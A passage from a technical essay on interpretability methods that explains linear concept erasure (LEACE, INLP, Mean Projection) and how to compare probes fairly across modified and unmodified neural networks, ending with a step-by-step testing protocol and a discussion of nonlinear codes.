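The hidden state in the standard version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so it can't hold 779 separate copies of anything in perpendicular directions. Some of those projections must have been redundant. It also isn't very informative that a new probe performs at chance there, because little of the hidden state can have been left to probe.

### When no linear probe can beat a constant

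Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when linear erasure has succeeded. Let z be 1 for red and 0 otherwise, let p be the share of red examples, and let δ be the average red hidden state minus the average of the others. For a yes-or-no concept, their theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, for any convex loss.
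- The average hidden state is the same for both labels, so δ = 0.
- Every dimension of the hidden state has zero covariance with z.

A loss is *convex* if the loss on the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The usual loss for training a linear classifier is convex.

The second and third statements are the same fact in different notation, since

$$\text{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)\,\delta$$

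To get from equal averages to useless probes, take any linear probe w·h + b. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on the examples with a given label is at least its loss on the average of those examples:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot h + b,\, z) \mid z\big] \;\ge\; L\big(w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] + b,\; z\big)$$

If both labels have the same average hidden state, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that always gives the same answer. So for every linear probe, some constant answer does at least as well.

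For the other direction, start with the best constant answer under the usual log loss. This is a probe with w = 0 that always gives red the probability p. The slope of the expected loss as w moves away from zero is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - z)\,h\big] = -\text{Cov}(h, z)$$

If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, and the constant wasn't the best linear probe after all.

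The theorem also shows how to erase the concept. If we replace h with Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector, the covariance with z becomes P Cov(h, z). P therefore has to send the vector Cov(h, z) to zero, but it can leave every other direction unchanged. This is a *rank-one* change, which subtracts a multiple of a single fixed vector from each hidden state. Mean Projection is one such change, so it has the same guarantee.

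LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, as measured by the mean squared distance. With μ as the overall average and Σ as the covariance matrix of h (assumed invertible), the formula for a yes-or-no concept comes to

$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{v \cdot (h - \mu)}{v \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE measures how strongly a hidden state represents red along v, the weights of the best least-squares probe, and then subtracts along δ. INLP measures and subtracts along the probe's direction, so it needs more rounds.

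In the unequal-noise example, v points along (4, 1) and δ along (1, 1). LEACE replaces h₁ with (h₁ − h₂)/5 and h₂ with −4(h₁ − h₂)/5, which removes y from both dimensions. The mean squared change is 9.6, compared with 10.5 for Mean Projection and 13 for two rounds of INLP, which delete the whole hidden state.

Erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a newly trained classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

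The guarantee is slightly weaker than "chance accuracy". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the class averages are equal. Accuracy can also exceed chance. Suppose h₁ is always 0 for other colours, and for red it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest. Both averages are 0, so the usual training gives h₁ no weight. But the rule "red if h₁ is below −0.5" is right 87.5% of the time when half the examples are red.

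The theorem also requires the averages to be exactly equal. An eraser computed on one sample leaves small differences between the averages in another, which probably explains why some of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' new probes were still slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

### Deleting a dimension or a direction

LEACE works on any model, so a new probe scoring at chance afterwards doesn't show whether red was moved or duplicated. If dimensions 1 and 2 are exact copies, deleting the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), erases red from both, while zeroing dimension 1 leaves the copy in dimension 2 intact. If red had moved to dimension 1 instead, the mean difference would point along dimension 1, so the two deletions would be the same and either would erase red.

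Deleting dimension 1 therefore tests whether all the information about red was moved there, and a probe trained after the deletion is the same as a remainder probe. Deleting a direction only tests whether red can somehow be made unreadable to linear probes, which is always possible. People who only want to erase red at that layer may prefer to delete a direction, but this doesn't show whether all the information about red was in dimension 1.

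The theorem is still useful for the remainder test, where it implies that a linear probe on dimensions 2 to 64 can beat a constant exactly when red and the other colours have different averages in at least one of those dimensions. One could in principle compute the 63 differences instead of training a probe, but I expect a trained probe to be easier to interpret. None of the measured differences will be exactly zero, and their sizes alone don't show how readable red is. A difference of 0.1 is useless if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, but gives almost perfect accuracy if the standard deviation is 0.01.

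A deletion also has to be complete to keep a new probe from finding the concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a softer edit that shrinks some directions without removing them. A newly trained probe can undo this by making its weights larger. Multiplying h₁ by 0.01 may well make an old probe fail, but a new one would do as well as before, apart from effects of limited data and numerical precision.

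Both kinds of deletion can appear to work on a dataset as a whole but fail on part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a probe might be unable to detect gender when all professions are pooled, yet still detect it among nurses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate linear probes within each class of the main task and found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

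Fraser's model with colour names and numeric codes could have this problem. If dimension 2 were y for names and −y for codes, the two would cancel in the averages, and a remainder probe trained on both together would perform at chance, even though one trained on names alone would be perfect. Anyone running the missing remainder probes on a model like this should run them separately for each kind of input.

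### What recent erasures leave behind

Linear erasure often leaves information that a nonlinear probe can still find. In the GloVe experiments, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after one Mean Projection, so INLP's 34 additional deletions gave no extra protection against this probe.

Methods designed to resist nonlinear classifiers have had mixed results. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed gender or race from BERT's hidden states and tested whether several nonlinear classifiers could still recover it. On each of three datasets, the best earlier method they tested left the strongest classifier 12 to 14 percentage points above chance if BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points if it hadn't. Their own method reached chance but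 reduced task accuracy by an amount that varied a lot. The loss was mild for a DeepSeek model when the eraser could use the task's labels, and more noticeable for BERT without them.

The number of dimensions deleted in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) isn't a count of copies either, because the user chooses how many to keep. The method can start with a version of LEACE, and then looks for a smaller space in which the whole distribution of hidden states, not just the average, is the same for every label. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no choice is best in general.

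After a concept is erased at one layer, the next layer can make it linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used rank-one LEACE to erase a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of a transformer's first block. The R² of a newly trained probe fell from 0.903 to about zero. Immediately after the second block's attention step, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unmodified model. The erasure had removed the linear form of the information but left enough for the next layer to rebuild it. It also affected a different concept, the galaxy's redshift, which was still slightly harder to read at the end of the encoder.

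That model had finished training before the erasure. Belrose and colleagues wondered in 2023 whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a case where this happened. With LEACE applied at layer 9 and all weights still trainable, a new linear probe got an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The two classes had nearly the same average, but their hidden states varied in different directions. Linear probe performance recovered within two layers.

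This is a reason to be careful with any method that penalizes linear readability in the remaining dimensions during training. In the colour transformer, such a penalty could bring the remainder probe at one layer down to chance while red stayed available to later layers. Training new remainder probes at the next few layers would check for this and take little compute.

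## How can probes on a modified and an unmodified model be compared fairly?

Probe scores from a modified and an unmodified model can differ for reasons unrelated to where the concept is represented. The probes may be out of date, too heavily regularized or trained on too few examples, and the models may differ in ways other than the modification. Several of these problems can make a concept seem to have left the remaining dimensions when it hasn't.

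### What to leave out of the unmodified model

The remainder probe on an anchored colour transformer excludes dimension 1 because training put red there. Dimension 1 has no special role in an unanchored transformer, so it isn't obvious what that model's probe should exclude.

Suppose the unanchored model happens to keep most of red in dimension 17, with a signal of 1.9 there and 0.6 spread over the rest, in the signal-and-noise model used earlier. Suppose the anchored model has the same arrangement, but in dimension 1. Its remainder probe scores 72.6%. There are at least four scores from the unanchored model to compare this with:

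| Left out of the unanchored model | New probe | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 97.7% | What would dimensions 2 to 64 hold if nobody had anchored red? |
| One dimension at random, averaged over many draws | 97.3% | How much does a probe lose when it loses any one dimension? |
| The best single dimension, found by search | 72.6% | Was red already concentrated in a dimension nobody had picked? |
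| The best direction, found by a probe | 50% | How much can someone remove by searching, without special training? |

The first row is the right baseline for the claim that red left dimensions 2 to 64, and it shows a real fall of 25 points. But the third row shows that anchoring only changed which dimension red was in, without concentrating it, in this example.

Comparing the chosen dimensions with randomly selected ones controls for the number of dimensions, which matters more when many are chosen. Cloud and colleagues assigned half of a 32-number encoding to each group of digits. If a concept has a signal of length 2 spread evenly over 32 dimensions, removing a random half of them reduces the length to 1.41 and the probe's accuracy from 97.7% to 92.1%, even without any routing.

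The baseline in the last row, deleting one well-chosen direction, can't show whether red moved, because it brings a linear probe to chance in the anchored model too. It can be used to challenge the claim that anchoring makes red easier to delete. Anyone with labels can find such a direction after training, so the advantage of anchoring must be something else, such as knowing red's location in advance or doing less damage to other colours.

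Searching for the best dimension also inflates scores. On 100 held-out examples, the best of 64 dimensions that carry no information scores about 62% by chance. Choosing the dimension on one set of examples and scoring it on another avoids this inflation.

### Reused and retrained probes

It is tempting to train one probe on the unmodified model and run it on both, since that keeps the measuring instrument the same. Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions, (2y + n₁, n₂), where y is ±1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A probe with weights (1, 0) is right 97.7% of the time. If the modification rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, the state becomes

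$$(-n_2,\; 2y + n_1)$$

and the old probe reads only noise, so it falls to 50%. A new probe with weights (0, 1) scores 97.7% again. Nothing was lost. (After a rotation of 180 degrees, the old probe would be *wrong* 97.7% of the time.)

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an example of this in practice. Probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map, which multiplies each hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant, restored them in all nine cases. Fitting the map required pairs of old and new hidden states but no labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the drift was more complex than in the two-dimensional example. In another failure the paper describes, freshly retrained probes also lost accuracy, which is the evidence needed to conclude that information is gone.

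Measuring how far the hidden states or the probes have turned can't replace retraining the probes, because a concept can stay readable after a large turn. Nabi defines drift as the average cosine distance between two checkpoints' hidden states for the same inputs. A 90-degree rotation gives a drift of 1 but leaves every concept as readable as before. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared an image model before and after fine-tuning to recognize individual animals. The cosine similarity between the two models' probes for an animal's sex fell with depth, from about 0.95 in the first layer to about 0.25 in the last. Probes from one model still worked well on the other through most layers, and got worse only near the output.

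Reusing a probe tests more narrowly whether a monitor built for the old model would still work on the new one. A high score is also strong evidence that information survived, because the probe was not refitted to the new model. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this reasoning. It fits probes on sequences that follow the grammar rules kept in fine-tuning, tests them on sequences containing a deleted rule, and reports the best layer's score. A good score means that some layer still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. A poor score is ambiguous, because the model may still represent the deleted rules in a different way.

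Reusing a probe trained on all dimensions and zeroing dimension 1 is a worse test than training a new probe on the remaining dimensions. If dimension 2 holds an exact copy of dimension 1, the old probe may have put no weight on it, but a new probe would find it.

### Penalties and the scale of the hidden state

People usually train probes with a *ridge penalty*, which discourages large weights. For a least-squares probe on a single centred dimension h, with a penalty of λ per training example, the best weight is

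$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, y)}{\text{Var}(h) + \lambda}$$

Without the penalty, the denominator would be Var(h) alone. With λ = 0.1, a dimension with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 1/1.1, or 91%, of its unpenalized weight, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps 0.01/0.11, or 9%. If each determines y exactly, the R² is 0.99 for the first and 0.17 for the second, although both contain the same information about y.

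When a probe has only one weight, shrinking it doesn't change the sign of the prediction, so accuracy may not fall. Accuracy does fall when the copy is faint and other dimensions are noisy. For example, if the remaining dimensions include one perfect but faint copy, 0.1y, and 62 dimensions of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, a probe trained on them with 1,000 examples and λ = 0.1 is right only about 66% of the time. The penalty nearly removes the weight on the copy but barely shrinks the small accidental weights on the noisy dimensions.

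*Standardizing* subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples. In this example it brings the remainder probe to practically 100%. But it has costs of its own:

- It hides a change in size. If the modification shrank the old copy tenfold, the standardized scores would be the same for both models, even though later layers with the same weights would now receive a tenth of the signal.
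- It enlarges dimensions that hold almost nothing. A dimension that varies only through rounding errors ends up with the same spread as the others, which gives the probe more noise to fit.
- It rescales dimensions, not directions. If h₂ = m and h₃ = m + 0.1y, where m varies with a standard deviation of 1, both dimensions already have a normal spread. The faint copy is in their difference, and standardizing leaves it faint.

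The colour transformer is likely to have the last problem. It scales hidden states to length 1, so pulling red towards dimension 1 shrinks red's components in the other 63 dimensions. Those dimensions keep much of their spread because of the other colours, so standardizing won't enlarge any remaining trace of red. A penalty strong enough to stop the probe from detecting that trace would make anchoring look more successful than it was.

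Probes on the two models should share a procedure for choosing the penalty rather than one fixed value. For each probe, one can try a wide range of penalties, including some close to zero, and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples.

Scaling each hidden state to length 1 before probing is riskier than standardizing, because it removes the length. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a bird classifier that predicts visible features, such as a curved beak, and then the species. Fixing the lengths of both the hidden states and the feature weights hardly changed accuracy on the features (82.8% to 81.6%) but reduced accuracy on the species from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that the lengths had carried information about species. They changed the training rather than a probe, but a probe that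 needs the length would fail for the same reason.

### Too many dimensions and too few examples

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the share of all possible yes-or-no labellings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly. For N examples in D dimensions, in general position and with a constant term, it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{D} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most D heads in N − 1 coin tosses. With 64 dimensions, the share is 99.9% for 100 examples, exactly half for 130, about 1% for 160, and less than one in a million for 200. The drop occurs around the point where there are twice as many examples as weights.

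Large models usually have more hidden dimensions than the probe has training examples. Nabi used 400 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, where a linear probe could have separated the prompts however they were labelled. Perfect training accuracy was therefore guaranteed, and only the held-out accuracy was informative.

Held-out accuracy can understate the information in a large set of dimensions, because a probe with many weights estimates them less precisely. Suppose that dimension 1 has a signal of length 2 and the other 63 dimensions together have one of the same length, so a probe on either could reach 97.7% accuracy. With 100 training examples, an ordinary least-squares probe gets very close to that on dimension 1 but only about 87% on the other 63. With 1,000 examples, the probe on the other 63 gets 97.3%. The gap at 100 examples looks like a partial move, but it is entirely due to the small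 sample.

Comparing the modified model's remainder with the unmodified model's remainder mostly avoids this, since both probes have 63 dimensions, as long as they are also trained on the same number of examples. Plotting each score against the number of examples is still useful, because if the remainder probe's curve is still rising at the end, its last value underestimates the information in the remainder.

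Accuracy flattens near 100%, which can hide a real difference between the two probes. With signals of length 3 and 4, we would expect one error and no errors, respectively, on 1,000 held-out examples, which is too small a difference to tell the probes apart. Measuring usable information in bits helps somewhat. Training both probes on fewer examples, or on the same random subset of dimensions, may separate them better because it moves both scores away from 100%.

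### Controls with random labels and untrained networks

A probe can also score well by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, fixed across all its occurrences. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

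They tested ELMo, the early language model that also appeared in the work on conditional probing. "Untrained network" means ELMo's word representations passed through a network with no training:

| Hidden state | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
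| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two rows show a good reason to use linear probes, since a more flexible probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on memorizing nonsense.

The other rows matter more for comparing models. By accuracy, the second layer looks slightly worse than the first and barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer and in the untrained network, so probes there can use it. Similarly, if a modification makes individual words harder to recognize, a remainder probe's accuracy may fall by a point or two even though the concept hasn't moved.

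*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because they give a word like "love" one fixed tag when it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity can mislead. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, but its other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. I think it is right to, because a hidden state that identifies words well makes any labelling of words easy. So selectivity shouldn't be treated as a measure of the probe alone, but a difference in control accuracy between two models is still a useful warning.

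*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and people now adapt the controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when patched into a run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases in the main text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference was 0.284 in AUROC.

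Splitting the data by word is simpler when it's possible. If no word in the test set appears in training, memorized labels don't help and accuracy on the control task falls to chance. Fraser's colour probes already worked this way. The split also stops a probe from succeeding through geometry alone. A flat boundary can separate any single point on a sphere from the others, so without the split, a full probe for "is this pure red?" would succeed on random hidden states of length 1, as long as each colour always had the same state.

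#### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a score as well as the score itself. Imagine sending someone the labels of examples whose hidden states they already have. In the *online code*, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they retrain after every block. The total length is

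$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i + 1)$$

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap, so the code is short.

On ELMo's word embeddings, before any context is added, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task's random labels, so accuracy made the random labels look better encoded. However, the random labels needed a much longer code, 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 of the 10 probe settings tested, while description length ranked them correctly in all 10. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's first layer above the second with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and below it with another (97.38% against 97.48%), whereas the gap between the two layers' code lengths stayed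 large.

The contrast was similar in another set of experiments, which compared a trained network with an untrained one. Probes on the first layer scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits respectively.

Description length is useful for a remainder test because it penalizes a copy that is very hard to read. But it also favors small probes over large ones. By a common rule of thumb, learning one weight from 1,000 examples takes about 5 bits. If dimension 1 and the remainder both have a signal of length 2, encoding the labels takes about 90 bits once the weights are known, so the totals are roughly 100 bits for dimension 1 and 410 for the remainder. This gap would exist even after a perfect duplication, so the fair comparison is again between the remainders of the two models.

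An untrained network also provides a baseline for the remainder probe. If the score in the modified model falls to the untrained network's level but stays above chance, the remaining information may come from the input alone, not from training. The concept is still readable, so it hasn't been fully removed, but leaving information that training didn't add doesn't count as a failure of the modification.

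### Models that differ in more than the modification

Networks trained the same way from different random starting weights give different probe scores. The usual remedy is to train models in pairs. Both models in a pair have the same starting weights, data order and number of steps, but only one is modified. The score differences within pairs then vary less than the scores themselves.

*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) compared five such pairs of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned one model in each pair with additional material linking different fields, then trained probes on both models to predict which of two domains a text came from. At layer 16 of 32, probes were 0.78 percentage points less accurate on the models with the additional material. The researchers interpret this as reduced redundancy, meaning that the model has integrated the two domains and retains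 less separate information about each.

The experiment's strengths include a predicted direction registered in advance, paired seeds and a correction for four tests. At layer 8, where no effect was expected, the difference was +0.39 points, with an interval that included zero. The fall of 0.98 points at layer 28 was not significant after the correction.

The average fall of 0.78 percentage points is only about nine of the 1,181 texts per model. The one-sided p-value was 0.0064, against a corrected threshold of 0.0125. A two-sided test would give 0.0128, just above the threshold. The p-value also implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points for the average fall.

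The probe's size is a bigger concern. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and with five-fold cross-validation each probe had about 945 training texts. By Cover's theorem, a probe this large could have fitted any labels, so its held-out accuracy depended heavily on the ridge penalty. If the penalty was the same for both models, a small change in the scale of the hidden states might change the accuracy by a point.

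The result also doesn't show whether the hidden state holds several copies of the domain information. The probes took the whole hidden state as input, and such a probe can score the same with one copy as with two. Zahn and colleagues would need to probe parts of the hidden state to find out whether the domain had become readable from fewer of them.

The two groups also differed in task accuracy, which the additional material raised by 5.64 points. The lower probe score could be a side effect of whatever caused that gain. Zahn and colleagues trained other models on the same amount of material with the links between fields shuffled, and those gained only 1.74 points. Running the layer-16 probe on the shuffled models would be an easy way to check whether the lower probe score depends on the links or just on more training text.

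#### One probe for every variant

Saralajew and colleagues compared models with different architectures, which is harder. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores human-readable concepts, here 112 features of birds, and is meant to predict the species from those scores alone. These models differ in how they predict the species from the concepts, so their own accuracies aren't a fair measure of what the scores contain. In their main comparison, they therefore ignored the models' own predictions and trained the same type of linear probe on each variant's frozen concept scores.

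With everything else unchanged, the probe identified the species of 72% of birds when each of the network's scores could depend on most of the image, but only 43%, 32% and 16% as the scores were limited to successively smaller patches. For comparison, classifiers trained on human annotations of the same concepts reached 37.5%, so the unrestricted network's scores contain far more information about the species than the annotated concepts do. The paper acknowledges that changing the network may have changed more than the patch size.

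They found that a concept embedding model predicted the species with 76.9% accuracy, while a probe on its concept scores got only 69.7%. To check whether a poor probe caused that gap, they trained the same kind of probe on the model's internal embedding, where it got 75.0%. A standard bottleneck model had a smaller gap of 3.6 points, which they don't fully trust because the model's own classifier had trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe had to work with frozen scores. A probe on one model should always be compared with a probe on the other, never with a classifier that the network could adapt to during training.

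One of their results suggests that the common probe wasn't perfectly fair either. With the largest of the three patch sizes, it got 42.8% from the continuous concept scores and 46.0% from the same scores rounded to yes or no. Rounding can't add information, but it can make information easier for a linear probe to use, and it also changes the scale. One possible explanation is that the probe's ridge penalty was too strong for closely spaced scores, since the software they used for at least some of their probes applies one by default. Training until the optimizer converges, as they did, doesn't fix that. Whatever the cause, differences of about 3 points in their tables may not be good evidence of differences in information.

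#### Noise of the same size

Any change to a trained model's weights might damage the old copy of a concept. A natural control is to add random noise of the same size as the modification to the unmodified model's weights, then probe that model as well.

A 2026 experiment with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, used such a control, though not to locate a concept. Training on arithmetic changed each weight matrix by only about 0.03%, but it changed the hidden states on identical text by up to about 25% in the last layer. Random noise, scaled to match the change in each matrix, moved the deep hidden states about a hundred times less, so the size of the weight change alone can't explain the effect. The result comes from a single run.

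The random-noise control is weaker than it looks, because the noise is spread over all directions, most of which barely affect real hidden states. Gradient training changes weights along directions that the inputs use, so any training, even on meaningless rewards, would probably move the hidden states much more than noise does. Training for the same number of steps with shuffled rewards would be a stricter control.

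A model like Fraser's, which is anchored throughout training, has no earlier network to add noise to. The equivalent would be a sham modification, which means training a model with the same penalties but with a different colour, such as green, anchored to dimension 1, and then probing dimensions 2 to 64 for red. If red became harder to read there too, the penalties would be responsible rather than the anchoring of red. Training a few such models would take no more compute than training the originals, and would also help with the noisy comparison of full probes.

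### A protocol

The following steps combine these remedies for a model with chosen dimensions. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. *Fix the test in advance.* Write down the concept, the chosen dimensions, the layers and tokens, and the highest remainder score that would still count as "left". If the best layer is of interest, select it by the same rule in both models, using examples that play no part in the final scores.
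2. *Train at least five pairs of models.* Keep the starting weights, data order and number of steps the same within each pair, and add a sham-modified model to each. Check that all of them perform the task about equally well. If they don't, report the difference next to the probe scores.
3. *Split the examples by word or colour* into sets for training, choosing settings and final scoring. Use the same examples for every model, and at least ten times as many for training as the largest probe has weights.
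4. *Train new probes for all six scores.* Standardize the dimensions, choose each probe's penalty from the same wide range, and record how large the remaining dimensions were before standardizing. Plot the scores against the number of training examples.
5. *Add the removal baselines.* In the unmodified model, train remainder probes without the same-numbered dimensions, without random sets of equal size, and without the best set found by search.
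6. *Run the controls on the remainder.* Train one probe on random labels for each word, in both models, and one on an untrained network. If the split by word makes the random labels unlearnable, check that their score really is at chance.
7. *Report accuracy and bits.* If both models are close to the ceiling, repeat the comparison with fewer training examples.
8. *Calculate the difference within each pair* and base the interval on the variation between pairs. Thousands of held-out examples from one pair are no substitute for more pairs, since they only measure those two models more precisely.
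9. *State how much could remain.* On 1,000 balanced held-out examples, a remainder score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 53%.
10. *Decide by the rule from step 1.* Red has moved if dimension 1 is sufficient in the modified models, their remainder scores are below the limit in every pair, and the unmodified and sham-modified models' remainders are well above it. If the modified remainders have fallen but not that far, report how many bits are left. If the sham-modified remainders have fallen as well, the training method has made red harder to read without moving it.

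## What can a linear probe miss, and does the model use what it finds?

A remainder probe can mislead in two ways, even in a fair comparison. It may score at chance when information about red is still present, either in a form that a weighted sum can't recover or outside the activations given to the probe. It may also score well because it detects another concept that usually accompanies red, or because it detects a copy of red that the model never uses.

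### Codes that a weighted sum cannot read

Suppose two of the remaining dimensions, h₂ and h₃, are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a token is red exactly when they differ, as in the exclusive-or example. Red and non-red tokens both have the average (0, 0) in these dimensions, so the dimensions don't help a linear probe.

A later layer could read this code easily. Let relu(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, which is how many networks' units respond to their input. Then

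$$\text{relu}(h_2 - h_3) + \text{relu}(h_3 - h_2) = |h_2 - h_3|$$

is 2 for red tokens and 0 for all others. Two units are enough to turn something invisible to a linear probe into a number that any later layer can use.

A single dimension can hide a concept in the same way. Suppose h₂ is 1 or −1 for red and 3 or −3 for other colours, with both signs equally common. The averages are again equal, but the size of h₂ still shows whether the token is red, and its sign can encode something unrelated.

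A small neural network trained as a second probe on the remainder would catch both codes. If it also fails to find red, that is stronger evidence that red is absent, but not proof, because training a nonlinear probe isn't a convex problem and can get stuck. If it succeeds where the linear probe failed, red is still in the remainder but no longer linearly readable. The controls with random labels matter more here because flexible probes memorize easily.

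### How new labels made the Othello board linear

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin recounts a well-known case in which the choice of labels decided whether linear probes worked. In early 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal Othello moves. They trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and their most successful probes were nonlinear. In March 2023, Neel Nanda showed that linear probes also work if the labels instead mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

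Some algebra shows why this could matter so much. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let p be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc belongs to the player about to move if

$$m = c\,p$$

is 1. Suppose the model has one direction for m and another for p. A linear probe can then read m, but the colour is c = mp, which is an exclusive or. If m and p are independent and each is positive half of the time, a linear probe for colour gains nothing, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine the two. This fits another of Baldwin's results, that a linear probe could read whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy.

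Nanda avoided the problem by training probes on alternate moves, so that p was nearly always the same. Baldwin instead relabelled every position, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the turns then stop alternating. With the new labels, Baldwin's linear probes classified over 97% of squares correctly in each of the last four of the model's eight layers.

A remainder probe that fails for red might likewise succeed for a slightly different concept. For instance, a model could store whether the second colour in a sum matches the first, and combine that with the first colour to recover the second. We can't try every relabelling, but if a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, it makes sense to look for a more natural description of the concept before calling the code nonlinear.

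### The trace left by a fixed length

The colour transformer scales each hidden state to length 1, so a nonlinear probe can recover red from the combined length of the 63 numbers other than h₁. In the earlier example, h₁ is 0.9 for red, so the other numbers have a combined length of 0.44. That length is 1 for a colour with h₁ at 0, so any threshold between 0.44 and 1 separates the two.

Training hasn't copied anything here. The length of the remainder follows from the value in dimension 1, h₁, so even after a perfect move it reveals the size of h₁, though not its sign. In Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoder without repulsion, cyan was at the negative end of the red dimension, so a probe couldn't have distinguished red from cyan by length alone.

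Whether a *linear* probe can detect red depends on the direction of the remaining part of red's hidden state. If that part points one way as often as the opposite way, it averages to zero and a linear probe can't use it to detect red. If it always points the same way, while the remaining parts for other colours point in random directions, the other colours' components along red's direction have a standard deviation of 1/√63, or about 0.13. Red's component of 0.44 is then about 3.5 standard deviations from their mean, and a linear probe would easily find it.

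To distinguish the trace from a real copy, we can rescale the vector of 63 remaining numbers to length 1 for each token and train a new nonlinear probe on it. If the probe can no longer read red, the information was only in the vector's length. Rescaling is a bad default for probes because it discards information, but this test needs to remove the length.

The trace can also matter for deletion. After Fraser and Wielopolski zero the weights for the red dimension, their network still rescales the state to length 1, so the decoder can't use the length. But they warn that the values before rescaling might be smaller for certain inputs and so reveal what someone removed. They leave open whether this would help an attacker in practice.

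Their milder intervention subtracts the red component while the network runs, without rescaling the state. If h₁ is 1 for pure red, the subtraction leaves 64 zeros in the transformer (or four or five in the autoencoder), a state that no other colour produces. The autoencoder's decoder turned red hues into dark grey, with an error of 0.28 on pure red, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant middle grey would give. A newly trained decoder could still learn that an all-zero state means red, even though the original decoder's output makes the removal look successful.

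### Information at other tokens and in later layers

Even a perfect nonlinear probe on one hidden state can't rule out copies elsewhere, since attention heads can bring red to the "=" in any layer. A probe might find no trace of red at "=" after layer 1 even though the model has it there after layer 2. Deleting red at "=" before attention brings it there would have no effect.

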